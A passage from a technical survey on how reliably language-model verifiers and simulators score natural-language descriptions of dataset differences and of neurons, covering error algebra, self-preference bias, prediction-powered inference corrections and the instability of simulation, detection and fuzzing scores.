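| contains business or finance keywords | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| discusses coronavirus-related topics | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| uses positive or uplifting language | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| has an informal tone | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| references violence or aggression | 0.17 | 0.06 |
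| mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| mentions disasters and crimes | 0.09 | 0.03 |

V′ is higher than V every time, with an average of 0.29 compared with 0.12. Dividing every V′ by 2.5 would not fix this, because the ratio of V′ to V varies from 1.3 for coronavirus to 5 for vivid imagery.

The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 13 findings, the correlation over all discoveries could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9. Some rankings are far off. Vivid imagery ranks second by V′ and coronavirus seventh, but people found a difference more than twice as large for coronavirus. V′ is therefore useful for deciding which hypotheses to check first, but a poor estimate of how large a difference is.

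Chance in the human ratings does not explain the gap, because the published p-values suggest that it typically shifts each V by about 0.04 but their average by only about 0.01. Several other causes could contribute.

One is that the team selected discoveries that were likely to pass. This favors discoveries with a high V′, and some of those values will be high by luck. For legroom, the p-value implies that V′ has a standard error of about 0.027. The luckiest of 60 equally good hypotheses would gain about 2.3 standard errors, or 0.06, which is about a quarter of the 0.22 gap. But selection also favors predicates on which the verifier's mistakes happen to increase V′, and more data does not reduce that advantage.

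The two scores also come from different halves of the data. Both halves should contain nearly the same difference, so the change of split explains little by itself. It matters mainly because it removes the part of V′ that was due to chance.

The human rating scale may explain more of the gap between V′ and V. Suppose the verifier answers yes for 50% of the reviews in A and 12% of those in B, so V′ = 0.38. Suppose also that people agree with every answer but choose "Likely Yes" (0.75) and "Likely No" (0.25) instead of the certain options. Then V is 0.38 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.19, close to the real value of 0.16. This is an extreme case, and the instructions to the crowdworkers were designed to discourage neutral ratings. The verifier was also trained on averaged human ratings, so it may have learned some of the same tendency to avoid the certain options.

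The last possible cause is that the verifier is wrong about many texts. Comparing its answers with people's on the same texts would show how much of the gap comes from the scale and how much from real disagreement. The 13 pairs of averages can't show this, but algebra narrows down which kinds of mistakes could explain the gap.

### Errors that shrink a difference and errors that create one

Two numbers describe a verifier that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of texts it says yes to among those where the predicate is true. Specificity is the share it says no to among those where the predicate is false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard formula for what such a model will report on average:

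observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the false-positive rate. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both corpora, subtracting the observed share in B from the one in A removes that term:

V′ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × V

This generalizes the formula for human raters who make random mistakes. The factor in brackets is at most 1, so equal errors can hide a difference but can't exaggerate it.

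Equal errors therefore can't explain why V′ was larger than V in all 13 cases, unless the human ratings shrank the differences even more. To produce the average ratio of 2.5, the human ratings would have had to shrink the true difference by at least 60%. That would take something like the extreme case of "Likely" answers together with many careless ones. Errors that differ between the corpora are a more natural explanation for at least part of the gap.

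Consider a predicate that is true of 20% of the texts in both corpora, so V = 0. The verifier's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its false-positive rate is 15% in A and 5% in B:

| Share of all texts | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate true, verifier says yes | 18% | 18% |
| Predicate false, verifier says yes | 12% | 4% |
| All texts the verifier says yes to | 30% | 22% |

V′ is 0.08, and all of it is error. Three of the 13 published findings have a human-rated V of the same size. With 8,500 texts in each corpus, about the average in the 2023 study, the standard error is 0.0067, so the false difference is 12 standard errors from zero and its p-value is below 10⁻³⁰. With only 100 texts in each corpus, it would be 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is not statistically significant.

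The 2023 system computed its p-values from its verifier's answers, so they don't show whether those answers are right. The p-value for "argues for a path forward" was 2 × 10⁻⁷³, which means that random sampling almost certainly didn't cause the difference in the verifier's answers. People confirmed this difference, with a p-value of 0.0001. For the headlines about disasters and crimes, the p-value was 0.000005 with the verifier's answers and 0.07 with human ones.

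Unequal errors can also reverse a finding. If the predicate in the example is true of 24% of B instead of 20%, the verifier will label it true for 25.4% of B and still for 30% of A. V is then −0.04, but V′ is about +0.05.

False-positive rates will often differ between corpora, because a verifier is most likely to wrongly accept texts that nearly fit the description, and one corpus may contain more of them. Suppose the verifier counts any complaint about an uncomfortable seat as a complaint about legroom, and the subsidiary has more broken seats. The subsidiary's reviews will then produce more false positives. The same mechanism could have helped push V′ above V in the 13 findings. A proposer may describe a broad difference with too narrow a phrase, and a verifier that accepts near misses will then score the phrase as if it accounted for the whole difference.

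### How often wrong labels lead to wrong findings

The problem is common in practice. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models do 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the same form as those in this field, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with a model's labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

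For GPT-4o, one of the best models they tested, the results were:

- Where the human labels gave no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels gave one in 26% of cases.
- Where the human labels gave a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.
- Where both gave a significant difference in the same direction, its size was off by about 40% on average.

The researchers combine the first two kinds of result into an overall error risk, which was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models.

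Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a p-value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's labels, that counts as a false positive, though the two results are nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues found that error rates were highest near the 0.05 cut-off, but they also found false positives among results with very small p-values, as expected from the algebra.

The paper also compared GPT-4o with labels assigned completely at random. The random labels missed 93% of the real differences but produced false ones in only 8% of cases, less than a third of GPT-4o's rate. Random mistakes are equally common in both groups of texts, so they rarely create a false difference. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes, but they must often have been more common in one group than in the other.

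A verifier's accuracy only partly indicates whether its findings are true. Of the variation in errors that the researchers could predict, accuracy explained only about 8%. In one task, a model had an accuracy score (F1) of 96% but still led to the wrong conclusion for 16% of hypotheses. High agreement between human annotators didn't predict reliable findings either.

Researchers can also try different verifiers and prompts until they get the result they want. Baumann and colleagues used between five and seven prompts per task. Even with only the seven best models, 70% of the hypotheses that had no significant result with human labels had one under at least one combination of model and prompt. Fixing the verifier and its prompt in advance prevents this, and reporting the results for several verifiers reveals it.

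### How accurate newer verifiers are

Most of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task very close to a verifier's. Each model judged whether a text met a single criterion. The criteria included instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", so the researchers knew the right answers.

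On these instructions, the models were right 81% to 91% of the time. GPT-5 scored 91%, and Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89%. The made-up verifier in the example above is right about 86% of the time in corpus A and 94% in corpus B, or 90% overall. So a verifier as accurate as a strong 2025 model is on simple criteria could produce that false difference, if its error rates differed as much between the two corpora.

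The results varied much more when the models had to judge whether a piece of code would pass a given test. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and Gemma 3 4B only 46%. No single accuracy figure for a model applies to every predicate. Someone who needs to know how well a verifier handles "mentions lack of legroom" has to compare its judgments with people's on that predicate.

Future models will probably do better, but a language model is the wrong tool for checking some predicates. A few lines of code can find commas or hyperlinks without error, using very little compute. Zhong and colleagues noticed this about hyperlinks in 2022, and it still applied to GPT-5. Researchers could ask the proposer to write a program whenever its predicate allows one, and use a verifier only for predicates such as "has an informal tone".

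### Training a proposer to please its verifier

A verifier's mistakes do more harm when a system searches for descriptions that score well. Zhong and colleagues tested this in a small 2023 experiment, using Flan-T5 as both proposer and verifier on simplified problems, each with two groups of four texts. For each of 30,000 problems, the model wrote and scored eight hypotheses. The team then trained it to write the highest-scoring one.

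The training raised average V′ on new problems from 0.22 to 0.37. V, which crowdworkers rated on 200 of these problems, rose from 0.07 to 0.10 (p = 0.02). The training therefore improved the hypotheses, but V′ overstated the gain by a factor of five.

The different scales of V and V′ may explain much of the difference between their rises. Before training, V was about a third of V′, so a rise of 0.15 in V′ should have come with a rise of about 0.05 in V. V actually rose by 0.03, about 60% of that. The rest of the difference may be chance, or the model may have learned to write phrases that its own verifier accepts too easily, such as vague ones that a lenient verifier can match to many texts.

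Choosing the best of 60 candidates by V′ puts a weaker form of the same pressure on a system. The remedy is again to measure the final result with something that played no part in the search. Using new texts is not enough if the same verifier reads them, because it will repeat its mistakes. The final check needs human raters, or at least a different model.

### Models that favor their own family

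Using a different model to check descriptions is better only if it doesn't share the errors of the model that wrote them. Many studies have found that language models rate their own outputs, and those of closely related models, too highly.

Pombal and colleagues measured how much models favor their own outputs, using criteria that a program can check. When an output failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own code than code from unrelated models, but both rates were small, since it was right 97% of the time overall. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may also misunderstand it in the same way when checking the code, so the gap may not come from favoritism. On the simple instructions, nearly all the models favored themselves, but the effect was statistically significant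 for only two of the 12.

A verifier can favor its own texts when the corpora are outputs of two language models, though not when they contain human writing, as most corpora in this field do. VibeCheck's two judges, for instance, came from the same families as some of the chatbots it compared. Suppose a predicate such as "follows the user's instructions" is true of 20% of both models' answers. If a verifier wrongly passes 10% of the failing answers from an unrelated model and 15% of those from its own family, V′ will be 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, even though the true rates are equal.

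A model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so a preference alone doesn't show bias. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the support they got from a judge in the same family with the support they got from judges in three other families. In all four families tested, the judge from the same family gave more support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler method, which compares how one judge treats different families, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

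Familiarity seems to play a large part in this bias. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the bias, but the result suggests that a verifier may also treat two sets of human texts differently if one is closer to what it would write itself.

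Models differ in how much they favor their own outputs. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs too highly, even after controlling for quality. Two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low. GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family.

Hiding which model wrote each text is a sensible safeguard but doesn't help much. A 2026 system for finding side-effects of changes to a model does this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Majority votes by models from several families work better. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a vote by five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but some bias remained.

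A proposer and a verifier from the same model family can also misread a phrase in the same way, even when people wrote all the texts. If both treat "mentions people" as true of any text written in the first person, the proposer will suggest the phrase for diaries and the verifier will confirm it. A verifier from another family might disagree, which would show that the phrase is ambiguous, but the two verifiers could also agree and both be wrong.

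### Correcting the verifier with human labels

Human labels on a small random sample can correct a verifier's answers on the whole corpus. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this at Berkeley. People label some texts that the verifier has also labeled. The average difference between the two sets of answers shows how far off the verifier is, and subtracting it from the verifier's average on the large corpus gives a corrected estimate. For a difference between two corpora, this becomes

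corrected V = V′ − (average error in A − average error in B)

where an error is the verifier's answer minus the human one, so a wrong yes counts as +1 and a wrong no as −1.

Take the false difference of 0.08 again, and suppose that people label 400 other texts from each corpus, chosen at random. With the error rates above, the results would be about as follows:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
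| Wrong yes | 48 of 400 | 16 of 400 |
| Wrong no | 8 of 400 | 8 of 400 |
| Average error | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Verifier's share on 8,500 texts | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Corrected share | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The corrected V is 0.08 − (0.10 − 0.02) = 0, the right answer.

The 95% confidence interval combines two sources of uncertainty for each corpus, the variance of the errors divided by the number of human labels and the variance of the verifier's answers divided by the number of texts it read. Here the interval is 0 ± 0.045. Without the correction it would be 0.08 ± 0.013, which is much narrower but doesn't contain the true value.

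It is essential to estimate the errors separately in each corpus. If the researchers combined all 800 human labels and subtracted one average error of 0.06 from both sides, the subtraction would cancel out and V′ would stay at 0.08. An older correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend for evaluating chatbots, turns the formula for the observed share around:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

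The correction also gives 20% for both corpora if it uses each corpus's own error rates. If it uses one combined specificity of 0.90, it gives 25% for A and 15% for B, which would increase the false difference from 8 to 10 percentage points.

Most of the precision in this example comes from the human labels. The 400 labels per corpus would give an interval of ± 0.055 without a verifier. Adding the verifier's answers on 8,500 texts improves precision about as much as increasing the human labels from 400 to 620. If the verifier had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% in both corpora, using it with the same 400 labels would give about the same precision as 2,500 human labels alone. A more accurate verifier therefore saves money on labeling, even though the correction accounts for the errors of a bad one.

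A very poor verifier can make the plain method less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) uses the data to choose how much weight to give the verifier's answers, from none to full. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) works out how many human labels a study needs for a given chance of detecting an effect, and warns that treating a model's answers as human labels makes a study look more powerful than it is. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting a true V of 0.08 would take about 250 human labels per corpus with the verifier and about 390 without it.

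Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced and tested on 18 labeling tasks, applies the same idea to each text. It gives every text a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being chosen for human labeling

Texts that nobody labeled keep their prediction, a number between 0 and 1 based on the verifier's answer. If people label one text in 20 and answer no for a text with a prediction of 0.7, its corrected label is 0.7 − 0.7 × 20 = −13.3. That value makes no sense for a single text, but the text stands in for 20 similar ones, so the average over the corpus comes out right.

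Researchers can use the corrected labels directly in a regression, such as one that adjusts for flight length. The probability of sending a text to human raters can vary between texts, as long as the researchers know it and it is never zero. For a rare predicate, they can send raters more of the texts that the verifier marks as matching, instead of paying them to read hundreds of reviews that obviously don't mention legroom. Zhong and colleagues suggested a similar use of the verifier in 2023 to make human ratings cheaper.

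Human labels are still necessary, even with these correction methods. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using 25 to 1,000 human labels. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate above 30%. The correction methods reduced it sharply, in one case to the intended 5%, but missed many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. The models apparently made too many errors for their extra labels to help much.

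Correction also relies on conditions that a study of descriptions could easily break. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the data used for the correction must not have helped to train the model, because the model's errors on that data will look too small. Ratings used to fine-tune a verifier therefore can't be used again to correct it. The correction also doesn't solve the problem of having many hypotheses to check. At 2023 prices, labeling 800 texts would cost nearly $300 per predicate, so researchers would apply the correction only to the few hypotheses they plan to report.

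If the human labelers share a bias, the corrected estimate will have it too, as Chew and Williams (2026) point out in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. They propose a second correction, in which experts recheck a random sample of the human labels, checking more of them where two labelers disagree. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the experts' labels. In a study of contracts, a verifier could read all of them, crowdworkers a few hundred, and a lawyer perhaps a hundred. The lawyer's labels would then define what counts as "contains a license grant that is irrevocable".

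## Simulation scores for descriptions of neurons

Testing a description of a dataset takes human labels, but researchers can test a description of a neuron against the neuron's activations, which the network computes for every token. A language model called the simulator predicts these activations from the description alone, and the simulation score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. In their 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that use this score, more than for any other measure.

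### From excerpts to a correlation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The procedure for one neuron is:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the network and record the neuron's activation on every token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the number of texts as 50,000.
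2. Show the explainer some of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, with the activations scaled to run from 0 to 10. The explainer writes a short description.
3. Give the simulator the description and other excerpts, without the activations. For each token, the simulator assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. If the simulator gives 8 a probability of 70% and 9 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 8.3.
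4. Pool the tokens of all the test excerpts and calculate the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real activations a:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(s − mean s)²]

Suppose a neuron responds to the names of cities, and the test text is "Yesterday coastal Bergen and northern Tromsø harbours froze". If each word is one token, the real activations might be 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0. Three descriptions could lead to these simulations:

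| Description | Simulated activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| names of cities | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0.99 |
| words about geography | 0, 5, 8, 0, 5, 8, 5, 0 | 0.73 |
| the city of Bergen | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.76 |

For the correct description, the formula gives 96 / √(98 × 96) = 0.99. "Words about geography" is too broad, since it leads the simulator to predict activations on three words that don't activate the neuron. It still scores 0.73, because the simulator gives the highest values to the right two words. "The city of Bergen" misses one of the two cities and scores about the same. A score in the 0.70s therefore shows that a description is partly right, but not whether it is too broad or too narrow.

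A correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If the simulator predicted 4 for each city instead of 8, the score would still be 0.99. This is convenient because nobody expects a short phrase to convey how strongly a neuron responds in absolute terms.

The 0-to-10 scale can hide most of the differences among a neuron's usual activations. If these lie between 2 and 6 but a single text pushes the neuron to 100, scaling by the maximum turns them into 0.2 to 0.6, which round to 0 or 1.

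### Most neurons of GPT-2 XL scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. A correlation of 0.8 means that the simulated activations account for 64% of the variation in the real ones. OpenAI called most of the high-scoring neurons "not very interesting" and said that GPT-4 failed to describe many interesting ones.

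A score may be low because the description is wrong, because the simulator applies a good description badly, or because the neuron responds to several unrelated things that no short phrase covers. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the neurons themselves were a large part of the problem. The team looked for weighted combinations of neurons that were easy to describe. They started with a random combination, described it, simulated its activations from the description, adjusted the weights to match the simulation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10 of the network, according to Atkinson and Feucht, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The same explainer and simulator could therefore do much better on units chosen to be easy to describe. Researchers hope that sparse autoencoders will also find such units, although their training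 rewards sparse activations rather than easy descriptions.

GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and used them to simulate the neurons' activations, which raises the same concern as using a proposer and verifier from one model family. A description could contain wording that helps GPT-4 predict activations but means little to people. The OpenAI team checked for this and found that people tended to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions. People also wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did at the time.

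A high score was still weak evidence that a description was precise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions GPT-4 rated highest, those of the top 0.6% of neurons, and found a precision of only 0.64.

### Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, made the method efficient enough to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They did the work at Transluce, the lab Schwettmann and Steinhardt founded. Activations in this model can be positive or negative, so the team described both ends of each neuron's range. One neuron, for example, relates to the west coast at one end and the east coast at the other.

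The team took excerpts of up to 95 tokens from chatbot conversations and web pages, and divided them into three equal parts. The explainer read 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts from the first part, with the most active tokens in double braces. This format led to better descriptions than a list of numbers did. The explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each end of each neuron.

The team chose among the 25 by scoring them all on the second part of the data, using the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. This worked well for one neuron with five candidate descriptions. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest score, 0.86, went to a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The vague descriptions would fit many texts, but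 they barely help the simulator predict which tokens activate the neuron.

The explainer was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini. To train it, the team had the original model write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and used the highest-scoring ones as examples. The simulator was a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to predict activation levels directly. Describing the whole network cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

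For 100 random neurons, Choi and colleagues compared the results with descriptions by a human expert. The expert was one of the authors, the one who had scored best among four people in a trial. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. For both the expert and the system, the team picked the description with the best score on the second part of the data and then measured it on the third:

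| Simulator | System's descriptions | Expert's descriptions | Neurons on which the system won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, which could have given the system an advantage. The system still had a small lead with a simulator that had no such training (second row). But the system had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert had about three, so the comparison does not show that a typical machine-written description is better than a typical human one.

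The table also shows that the score depends on the simulator as well as the description. Changing the simulator lowered the score of the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, a much bigger difference than the one between the system and the expert. It isn't fair to compare the 0.61 with the 0.15 that neurons of GPT-2 XL averaged in 2023, because the network, the texts, the explainer and the simulator were all different.

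Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between words and activations that make no sense to people. Rewarding descriptions for high scores could then make the descriptions less readable. They suggest training the simulator on activations that people predict from a description.

Later work has kept the basic design. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to describe its own features does so better than other models do, including more capable ones. A simulator for Llama-3.1-8B that belindazli published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also scores descriptions by correlation.

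### Why the choice of test excerpts matters

Most neurons and features are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain no activations. Testing only on those excerpts would then give no information about what activates the neuron. OpenAI and Transluce therefore both mixed top-activating excerpts with random ones, but this mixture introduces two other problems.

A description can get a high simulation score even if it is too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the example in 2024 of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "don't stop" activates it more strongly, so that all of the top excerpts contain "don't". The explainer will probably write "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". If the test excerpts also come from the top, they never include "won't stop", and the description gets a perfect score. Holding back the test excerpts from the explainer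 doesn't help, because they were chosen in the same way.

EleutherAI found that when the explainer read only top-activating texts from GPT-2, its descriptions were too narrow and did worse on weaker activations. Descriptions based on texts from the whole range of activations did better.

The other problem is that an overly broad description, such as "the word 'stop'", fits every top excerpt. Human raters had the same problem with top-activating images. Only random text can show that the word also appears when the feature is inactive, and a few random excerpts are rarely enough. If "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't" in one excerpt in 200, five random excerpts have only a 2.5% chance of including a counterexample.

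In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions have this blind spot. In one test, they doubled the set of inputs that a correct description applied to by adding random ones, which simulates a description twice as broad as it should be. In the other, they removed half the inputs at random, which simulates a description that is too narrow. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

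Correlation did very well when the test inputs were a random sample of the whole dataset, falling for more than 99% of neurons in both tests. When half the inputs came from the top activations and half were random, it fell for only 60% of neurons in the test for broad descriptions.

A calculation shows why. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation over a random sample of all text is approximately

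r ≈ √(precision × recall)

A description that is twice as broad as it should be has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so r is about 0.71. Suppose the feature is active on one text in 1,000, and the test uses 25 top texts and 25 random ones. The description wrongly applies to about one text in 1,000, so there is a 97.5% chance that none of the 25 random texts is a counterexample, in which case the score is 1.

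A test that used only random text would need about 25,000 texts to include 25 that activate this feature. The same group made human ratings cheaper by picking many of the texts that were likely to matter, then correcting for that selection. Simulation scores could use this method instead of relying only on random text.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI proposed two tests that need less compute and ask for yes-or-no answers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) then used this approach on millions of sparse autoencoder features.

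In detection, a language model reads the description and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the range of activations, and 20 random texts that did not activate the feature. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and non-activating texts that the model classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5.

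In fuzzing, the texts all activate the feature, and some tokens in each are marked. The model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marked tokens activate the feature in 50 of the 70 texts and are randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other 20.

Detection rewards a description for identifying the right kind of text, while fuzzing rewards it for identifying the right words within a text. Suppose that most texts with "don't stop" in the dataset are song lyrics. The description "song lyrics" would do well in detection because it picks out most of the right texts. It would do badly in fuzzing if it didn't help the model tell a correct mark on "stop" from an incorrect mark on another word.

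Narrow descriptions score lower on detection because the activating texts come from the whole range. If 40% of the activating texts contain "won't stop", a description that mentions only "don't" will get the other 60% right, so its balanced accuracy will be 0.80 even if it gets every non-activating text right.

Neither detection nor fuzzing is good at catching broad descriptions. In detection, the description "the word 'stop'" correctly classifies every activating text, and with "stop" in one silent text in 200, its expected balanced accuracy is 0.9975. In fuzzing, it can get a perfect score, because no text in the test contains "stop" without activating the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness on real neurons. When they made the descriptions twice as broad, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of neurons.

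The remedy is to choose texts that don't activate the feature but resemble those that do, such as texts in which "stop" follows "please". EleutherAI tried to find such texts by looking for features similar to the one under test. It put the results in an appendix because the approach did not yet account for features that are often active together.

The cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, agree only moderately with simulation. The average of a feature's detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with its simulation score. Fuzzing was also too hard for Llama 3 70B, the model that did the checking, which mostly failed to recognize incorrectly marked texts. But at 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o-mini cost $125 by detection or fuzzing, compared with $4,700 by simulation.

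### Scores that change with the sample

Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoders, or to pick the features with the most reliable descriptions. Both uses assume that a feature would get a similar score if someone repeated the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption on features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

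They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples from it, the explainer, or the wording of the description. For each change, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if a feature's scores vary as much as those of different features. The researchers consider anything below 0.5 poor. Their results, with Pythia first and Apertus second, were:

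| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on wording, but drawing new examples from the same texts changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another draw no more than two random lists would.

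Some of the variation between collections may be real. A feature that responds to programming terms should be easier to describe from computer code than from Wikipedia. But this can't explain why scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text.

Together, the four changes accounted for more variation than the autoencoder's design did, for every score and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. If a paper uses a single draw and finds one autoencoder slightly easier to interpret than another, the difference may come mostly from the draw.

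Average scores were much steadier than scores for individual features. Across the four collections, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. As with human relevance ratings, random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of features, but they remain in the score used to judge whether one particular description is right.

Averaging over repeated draws can help if the errors of different draws are independent. The ICC of an average over k draws is then k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the value for a single draw. For detection, reaching an ICC of 0.5 would take five draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. For simulation, the single-draw ICC was about zero, so no realistic number of draws would be enough.

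Choi and colleagues found more stable scores. When they scored the same descriptions of 100 neurons on two separate parts of their data, the scores were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average. They kept the descriptions fixed and chose the top excerpts from a vast amount of text, whereas van der Ben and colleagues took examples from 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. The instability may therefore depend on the setup, so it is worth measuring each time. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend running several draws and being cautious about a list of top features unless its overlap between draws is at least twice what chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the texts, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.

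### High scores without the description

A high score should mean that the description helped someone predict the activations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that simple rules can get high scores on common test sets without using the description.

Because simulation is scored on a mixture of top and random excerpts, a rule can get a positive score by identifying which excerpt activates the neuron, without identifying which word does. Suppose there are two excerpts of four tokens each. The neuron's activations are 0, 0, 9, 0 in the top excerpt and all 0 in the random one. A rule that predicts 1 for every token of the top excerpt and 0 for every token of the random one gets a correlation of 0.38.

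Chen tried such a rule on 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 data, where each neuron's five top excerpts come first in the file. Predicting activity on every token of the first five excerpts gave an average score of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, scored 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it did not see the order of the excerpts. Still, a score of 0.2 on these data is no evidence that a simulator can identify the words on which a neuron is active.

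The fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of features, had a different flaw. Most activating examples were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token, exactly in the middle. Correct marks therefore nearly always included that token, and incorrect marks rarely did. On 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

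Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and inferred which version the site had used. If the incorrect marks were in random places instead, the first rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, depends less on the reconstruction and scored 0.969. Incorrectly marked examples had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for the others.

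The models may not have used the shortcut. In the few examples where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, 16 for each model, they rarely followed it. Chen also tested whether the position of the peak changes which features score best. A commercial model called Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary text cut at random points. Its average score was 0.478 on the excerpts and 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the features ranked in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.73, and noise in the scores limited it to about 0.9 at most. The shortcuts therefore make the size of a score hard to interpret, but nobody has shown that they make good descriptions rank below bad ones.

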